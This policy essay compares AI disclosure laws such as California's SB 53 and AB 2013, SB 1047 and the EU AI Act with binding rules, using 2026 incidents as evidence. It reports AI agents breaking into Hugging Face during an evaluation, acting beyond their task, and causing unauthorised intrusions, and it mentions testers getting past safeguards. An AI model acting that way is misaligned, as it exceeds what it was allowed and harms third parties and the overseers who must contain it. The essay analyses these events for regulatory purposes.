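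The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what officials make companies do. Advocates often call for "nutrition facts for AI", and nutrition labels have a discouraging enforcement record. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. Consumers can sue only under state law, and competitors can sue only when a false claim harms them.

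AB 2013 has similar weaknesses. It names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. Disclosure can also expose a company to lawsuits, because admitting to using copyrighted work gives copyright owners evidence. A developer might reasonably prefer to risk the smaller penalty for saying too little.

The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing what companies do. Readers may not understand the information, and those who do may have no better option. If every good model was trained on most of the internet, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Companies may also respond in ways that make the information less useful. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could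 similarly label every model "high risk" to avoid being accused of hiding anything, and readers wouldn't learn which models to worry about.

All three gaps also affect disclosures about severe risks, but to different degrees.

| Gap | Training data | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A law could close much of it by giving people answers about particular works | Wider. No document can establish that a model won't cause a catastrophe |
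| Enforcement | AB 2013 names no enforcer, and outsiders can rarely check a summary | SB 53 names an enforcer and sets fines, which helps when a document is missing. False reassurance is still hard to prove |
| Impact | Customers have few alternatives, but copyright owners can sue | Customers have little personal stake, so more depends on regulators, insurers and other specialists |

The early responses to AB 2013 suggest that publication alone achieves little. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted documents, and Anthropic's was the most detailed, but Shen and her co-authors judged that none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies use training data. They made that judgement soon after the law took effect in January 2026, so it is better evidence of the documents' quality than of their long-term influence.

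### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure usually fails and that better drafting won't fix it. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they review its use in loans, medical consent, consumer contracts and other areas. They argue that it requires too much of everyone involved. Legislators have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and ordinary people have to read, understand and use them when making unfamiliar decisions.

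Readers also face many disclosures. A person might manage to study one, but most people reasonably prefer to spend their time on something else. American home loans alone can involve 50 disclosure forms, according to a study that Shen and her co-authors cite, and the forms have not stopped predatory lending. Simplifying each form doesn't reduce their number, and it can remove details that a borrower needed.

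Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure laws are popular because they let legislators respond to a scandal at little public expense and with little opposition. If such a law replaces one that would have worked better, the people it was meant to protect are worse off. SB 53 passed after the stricter SB 1047 failed, so the argument has some force in California. Nebhnani asks whether disclosure will be a "ceiling" on AI regulation or its beginning, and says the answer depends partly on whether state agencies can use the information they receive.

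The best reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique is that frontier AI disclosures don't depend on ordinary people reading them. Their evidence comes mostly from borrowers, patients and shoppers, who face a complicated choice once. Regulators, insurers and safety researchers read such documents as part of their jobs, can compare them from year to year, and get better at interpreting them with practice. Shen and her co-authors, who accept much of the critique, recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else.

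Intermediaries have helped people use disclosed information before. In unionised workplaces, union representatives and safety committees could help workers interpret the chemical sheets that many found baffling, but *Full Disclosure* notes that more than 90% of American workplaces had no union. In AI, the Midas Project read OpenAI's framework closely enough to accuse the company of breaking it, and customers did not need to read the framework themselves. The public benefits from such work only if enough people are paid to do it.

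Even expert readers are limited by what companies disclose. The investors in the pollution study were sophisticated, but they still had to rely on unaudited figures. A specialist can notice that a system card omits an important result and still be unable to find out what it was or make the company publish it. The reply therefore supports detailed disclosures to readers who can demand more information, but offers little support for short public summaries written for a general audience.

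### Documented uses of frontier AI disclosures

In a few publicly documented cases from 2025 and 2026, policy or practice changed after a disclosure. Most of these disclosures were voluntary.

| Disclosure | Voluntary or mandatory | What followed | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and Google's 2025 reports that their models had reached or might have reached warning levels | Voluntary | The California Report cited them, and SB 53 became law three months after that report | Moderate. They were a small part of the evidence, and the bill had other causes |
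| Anthropic's April 2026 account of Mythos's hacking ability | Voluntary | The White House considered mandatory review, then chose a voluntary scheme | Fairly strong, though other pressures may have contributed |
| Access for government testers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards | Voluntary and mostly confidential | The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies strengthened them | Strong |
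| Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts of the July 2026 breach | Not required by SB 53 | California investigated and sued OpenAI, which itself proposed a stronger law | Strong for the lawsuit, but no statute had changed by early December |
| OpenAI's safety framework, compared with its report on GPT-5.3-Codex | Mandatory under SB 53 | The Midas Project accused OpenAI of a violation, and OpenAI defended its reading | No confirmed change in practice |
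| Training-data summaries under AB 2013 | Mandatory | Researchers criticised them as too vague | No confirmed change in practice |

The safeguard tests are the clearest example of the full chain. The testers understood what they received, found specific faults, and reported them to engineers who could fix them. The companies also wanted the faults fixed. A developer hiding a problem would be less likely to invite testers, so these successes don't show what would happen if a law forced a reluctant company to cooperate.

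The evidence on the breach is harder to interpret, because the attack would have caused alarm however the public learned of it. Disclosure mattered mainly because it showed whose agents were responsible and how they had behaved. Without that information, California would have had no obvious company to investigate.

The lack of similar results from mandatory disclosures is only weak evidence against them. SB 53 is less than a year old, and some of its benefits would be invisible, because a developer that knows it must publish a test result may fix the fault first and then report a good result. Comparing companies above and below California's $500 million revenue threshold might reveal such an effect, but there are too few companies for a convincing study.

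None of the cases in the table involves a purchase or an insurance policy. Companies rarely explain publicly why they chose a supplier, and insurers keep much of their pricing private, so disclosures may have influenced purchases and premiums without leaving a public record. Researchers could find out by asking large customers which safety documents they read before signing a contract and insurers which ones they use to set premiums.

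## The choice between disclosure and binding rules

Under a pure disclosure law, a developer could publish a finding that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then release the model the next day. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even after the company identifies one in a model already in use.

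Developers still face some legal limits on how they handle risk. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promised filters must either add them or revise the framework. Victims can sue for negligence afterwards, but that does little to help if the harm is catastrophic. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a binding rule because it requires developers of the most powerful models to mitigate risks as well as assess them, but it doesn't specify which test results should lead to which precautions.

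### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good limits. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that reducing this uncertainty is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. Their best evidence comes from SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI introduced o1, which showed that models could also be made more capable by reasoning for longer before they reply. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, which was based on training alone.

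That is a good argument against relying on a computing threshold, but SB 53 uses the same threshold, so a disclosure law can miss the same models. The case for a first step also depends on somebody taking the next one. Singer, Bateman and colleagues accept this, writing that SB 53 should not be the last step and that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

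*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, is more favorable to the present law. It argues that disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. But it warns that developers must send quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, which could bury the important ones in "bureaucratic sludge". It also says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after 32 months developers could match a model at today's threshold with a quarter of the computing power, and SB 53 would not cover the new model.

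The Hugging Face breach complicates this position because it was a demonstrated risk, yet the state had no right to a report on it because legislators had defined incidents so narrowly. A law that imposes few duties can still produce good evidence, but only if its definitions are broad enough to cover such cases.

Critics who think disclosure is too weak point mainly to the stakes. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* notes that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work, and lets them release a model that fails their own tests. It adds that such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl, and that the 2008 financial crash happened despite extensive disclosure rules. The crash is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody knows how much worse finance would be without those rules. The point about failed tests is hard to answer,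 because disclosure works by prompting other people to act, and a catastrophe could happen before they do.

Critics still have to say what the binding rule should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency that can turn the industry's best practices into minimum standards, change which models the law covers, and respond to an emergency. Legislators would then not have to write technical limits into a statute, but the agency would face the same uncertainty they do.

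Nebhnani warns that disclosure also carries a political risk, because it can become the upper limit of regulation, pacifying critics and protecting the status quo. She describes two retreats to disclosure in California. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, and a law requiring companion chatbots to identify themselves replaced a bill that would have kept the chatbots from minors unless companies proved they were safe. New York made a similar retreat with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the final law follows California's disclosure model.

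So far, disclosure laws have not stopped stronger proposals. Illinois copied much of SB 53 and added mandatory audits, and members of Congress now propose powers to halt a model. A federal disclosure law is more likely than a state one to prevent stronger rules, because it can override state laws and Congress finds it hard to amend its own.

### What SB 1047 would have changed

The dispute over SB 1047 has become a test of these views. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". After the summer's attacks, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the critics had been wrong and that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

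He is probably right about reporting. The bill's final text required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Unlike SB 53's rule on loss of control, this requirement applied even if no one was hurt. The bill defined critical harm roughly as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and OpenAI could still have disputed whether an attack on one company increased the risk of either. The requirement would also have applied only if the agents' models met the bill's computing and cost thresholds.

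It is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on models with unreasonable risks did not apply to use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, which was too late for a shutdown to stop it. The duty to take reasonable care might have led OpenAI to isolate its tests better, but nobody can know, because a company can take reasonable care and still miss a software flaw.

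Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that SB 1047 would have allowed California to start setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. The dates support this, since SB 1047's annual audits would have begun in 2026 and those in Illinois start in 2028. But the breach came only seven months into 2026, so the first auditor might not have finished by then. The auditor also might not have examined the test environment.

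Two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, say they don't regret opposing it. Khanna blames the incident on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. He prefers federal regulation and wants an AI safety institute to regulate the method. Federal rules would cover every developer equally, but Congress had passed none by the time of the breach, and a Californian law would not have stopped Congress from acting later. Khanna's claim about the cause is also unproven, because the outside investigators agreed not to examine how the agents' behaviour arose in training.

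SB 1047 might also have had little effect, since companies might have delayed it in court or persuaded Congress to override it. The breach shows that the risk was real, but not that this bill would have reduced it.

### Rules that turn a finding into a duty

A legislature can go further than publishing test results, without banning models outright, by deciding in advance what must happen if a test goes badly. Such a rule has to specify the threshold, what evidence counts, who decides, what the developer must then do, and by when.

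The table compares an invented rule with two bills in Congress. The details of the FRONTIER Act come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November.

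| | Invented rule | FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Agents break into simulated outside systems in more than 1% of test runs | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | No fixed threshold; reviewers look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Evidence | 1,000 runs by an independent evaluator | A written finding, perhaps after a warning from a licensed verifier | The model, with information on its training, safety tests and release plans |
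| Who decides | A state agency | The Secretary of Commerce | The National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Duty | Stop unsupervised use until the model passes a new test | Obey an order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use | Generally, carry out the NSA's recommendations before release |
| Deadline | Five days for the agency to decide, two for the developer to comply | A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding | 30 days for the review, with a possible 30 more; the developer may release the model if the government is late |

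Suppose that on 1 March the evaluator reports 18 break-ins in 1,000 runs (1.8%). Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.8%, so the model is over the threshold. The agency issues its finding on 6 March. By 8 March the developer must have a person supervise every agent that uses the model, including agents used inside the company. The developer retrains the model, and in April the evaluator counts three break-ins in 1,000 new runs. The agency then lifts the restriction. Under a disclosure law, the developer would have published the 1.8% rate and could have carried on as before.

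### How such rules can fail

A threshold can trigger action too late. Under the hypothetical rule, a model that breaks out in 0.5% of runs passes. If its developer runs 100,000 agents a day and they behave as they did in the test, 500 will break out each day. The legislators chose a rate that sounded strict without asking how much people would use the model.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, observes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, but that the government can act only on large events. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours as a loss of control. But the Secretary could have restricted the model only after finding a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also bar federal officials from using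 any other power to restrict a model on those grounds.

Developers also have a reason to aim for a rate just below the limit. A model with a true break-in rate of 1.2%, slightly over the limit, has about a 35% chance of passing a set of 1,000 runs by luck, with ten break-ins or fewer. If the developer can run the test three times and submit the best result, that chance rises to about 72%. The rule should therefore count every run, and an evaluator should choose the tasks and change them regularly.

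Ball and Ramakrishnan make the more basic objection that a law applying only to models with dangerous properties gives developers a "perverse" incentive not to look for those properties. They would have the law apply to companies that spend a lot on AI, whatever their models can do. This solves much of the problem, since a large developer would have to test regardless of what it expected to find. It could still test badly, so a finding about whether a model is dangerous should not depend on the developer's tests alone.

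Finally, the company may dispute the finding. In the AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, clearer instructions cut the rate of malicious actions outside the task from 12% to 0.4%. Under a 1% threshold, the developer would have had to stop based on the first result but not the second. Both results are informative, so a legislature has to specify in advance which test conditions count.

In a dispute, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The developer can then demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day. A mistaken order could cost a safe company weeks of sales, but the expiry dates limit the damage. Gottheimer's bill puts the risk of delay on the government instead, so an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing its deadline.

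### What an agency needs

Any of these rules needs an agency that can understand a report, demand missing information, order a remedy and tell the public what it found. The agencies that receive most of the reports in California and the EU differ greatly on these points.

| | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office and the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Not guaranteed by SB 53 | Own staff, with advice from a panel of 60 experts |
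| Power to demand more | None under SB 53, though the attorney general can issue subpoenas | Can demand documents and test models itself |
| Authority to act | None; the attorney general can seek fines in court | Can impose fines and require safeguards and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Publication | Anonymised annual summary of incidents, from 2027 | Has not named the companies it questioned |

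David Evan Harris, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told Nebhnani that SB 53's effectiveness will depend on whether state bodies, particularly Cal OES, are equipped to evaluate the reports they receive. One small sign of progress is that Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study with Singer and Bateman, now works at Cal OES.

The state may need only a few people to check what developers disclose. Suppose six developers each send four risk summaries and 20 incident reports a year. If an expert needs five days to check a summary and two to check an incident report, this would take 360 working days a year, or less than two full-time jobs. Five investigations a year, each taking three people two months, would add another two and a half jobs. A team of four or five could do all this, if the state could hire people whom AI companies also want to employ.

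Expertise alone would not give Cal OES the authority to intervene. Nebhnani wants Californian agencies to compare risk assessments with independent benchmarks and order more testing or safeguards where necessary. Cal OES could make the comparisons without new legislation, but SB 53 gives it no power to order testing or safeguards. If its staff read a summary and concluded that a model was dangerous, they could only alert someone else.

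### The EU's first information requests

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them later that month, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

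Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One went to developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Some news reports merge the two. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), for example, describes more than 30 companies answering questions about safety. If Mondaq is right, the number of developers that received the safety questions is not public.

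The timing suggests that incidents can prompt regulators to use their powers. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that the EU's requests followed the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure of three unauthorised intrusions, and that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general announced his investigation into OpenAI soon afterwards, but he relied on general powers, while European officials could use a procedure designed for AI models.

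If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German site Heise, says that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' own accounts. Dependence on those accounts is a weakness of almost every disclosure in California, and testing by the regulator would address it.

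The EU has not yet shown that it will use its strongest powers. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab 48. A request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the AI Act covers a model's whole life cycle, although developers may dispute that for unreleased models. The Act gives models on the market before August 2025 extra time to comply, so two models from the same company can face different duties.

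### The federal debate at the end of 2026

President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. His June order on AI security lets developers give the government early access to their models, but states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House accord that he and six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary.

The companies have since added deadlines to the accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These promises are more specific than those SB 53 requires, and outsiders will be able to see whether the companies hired the auditors. But the companies can withdraw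 from their agreement with the government, and the accord sets no penalty for hiring a weak auditor or ignoring a bad report.

Some developers say they want more than disclosure. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, called for mandatory national safety rules in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This change makes legislation more likely, but a mandatory rule could require a company to stop using a dangerous model or only to publish a report. OpenAI's position on a rule that could delay one of its own releases would be better evidence of whether it supports binding limits.

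Members of Congress have proposed rules of both kinds. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to the bill because of the Hugging Face breach. A Senate draft went further in September. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November a business group, Leadership Now Project, also called for a power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

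The election strengthened supporters of regulation, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus on what a final bill would contain. The leading ideas it lists include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI had developed too fast, which suggests public support for action, though not for any particular rule.

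Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, but Trump can veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in mandatory rules for frontier models but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. Owen Daniels of the research centre CSET suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework for legislation. As AP describes it, that framework covers child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, and none of these provisions would require a developer to act on a dangerous test result.

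A compromise might trade stronger federal powers for an end to state laws, as the Senate draft would. That could be a good exchange if the federal agency had the staff and authority to stop a dangerous model. If negotiators weakened those powers but still overrode state laws, companies would have fewer duties than they do now, and Illinois could lose its audits before the first one took place. At the December panel that Keith reported, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed avoiding this by having Congress find the strongest protections the states have passed and match them in federal law.
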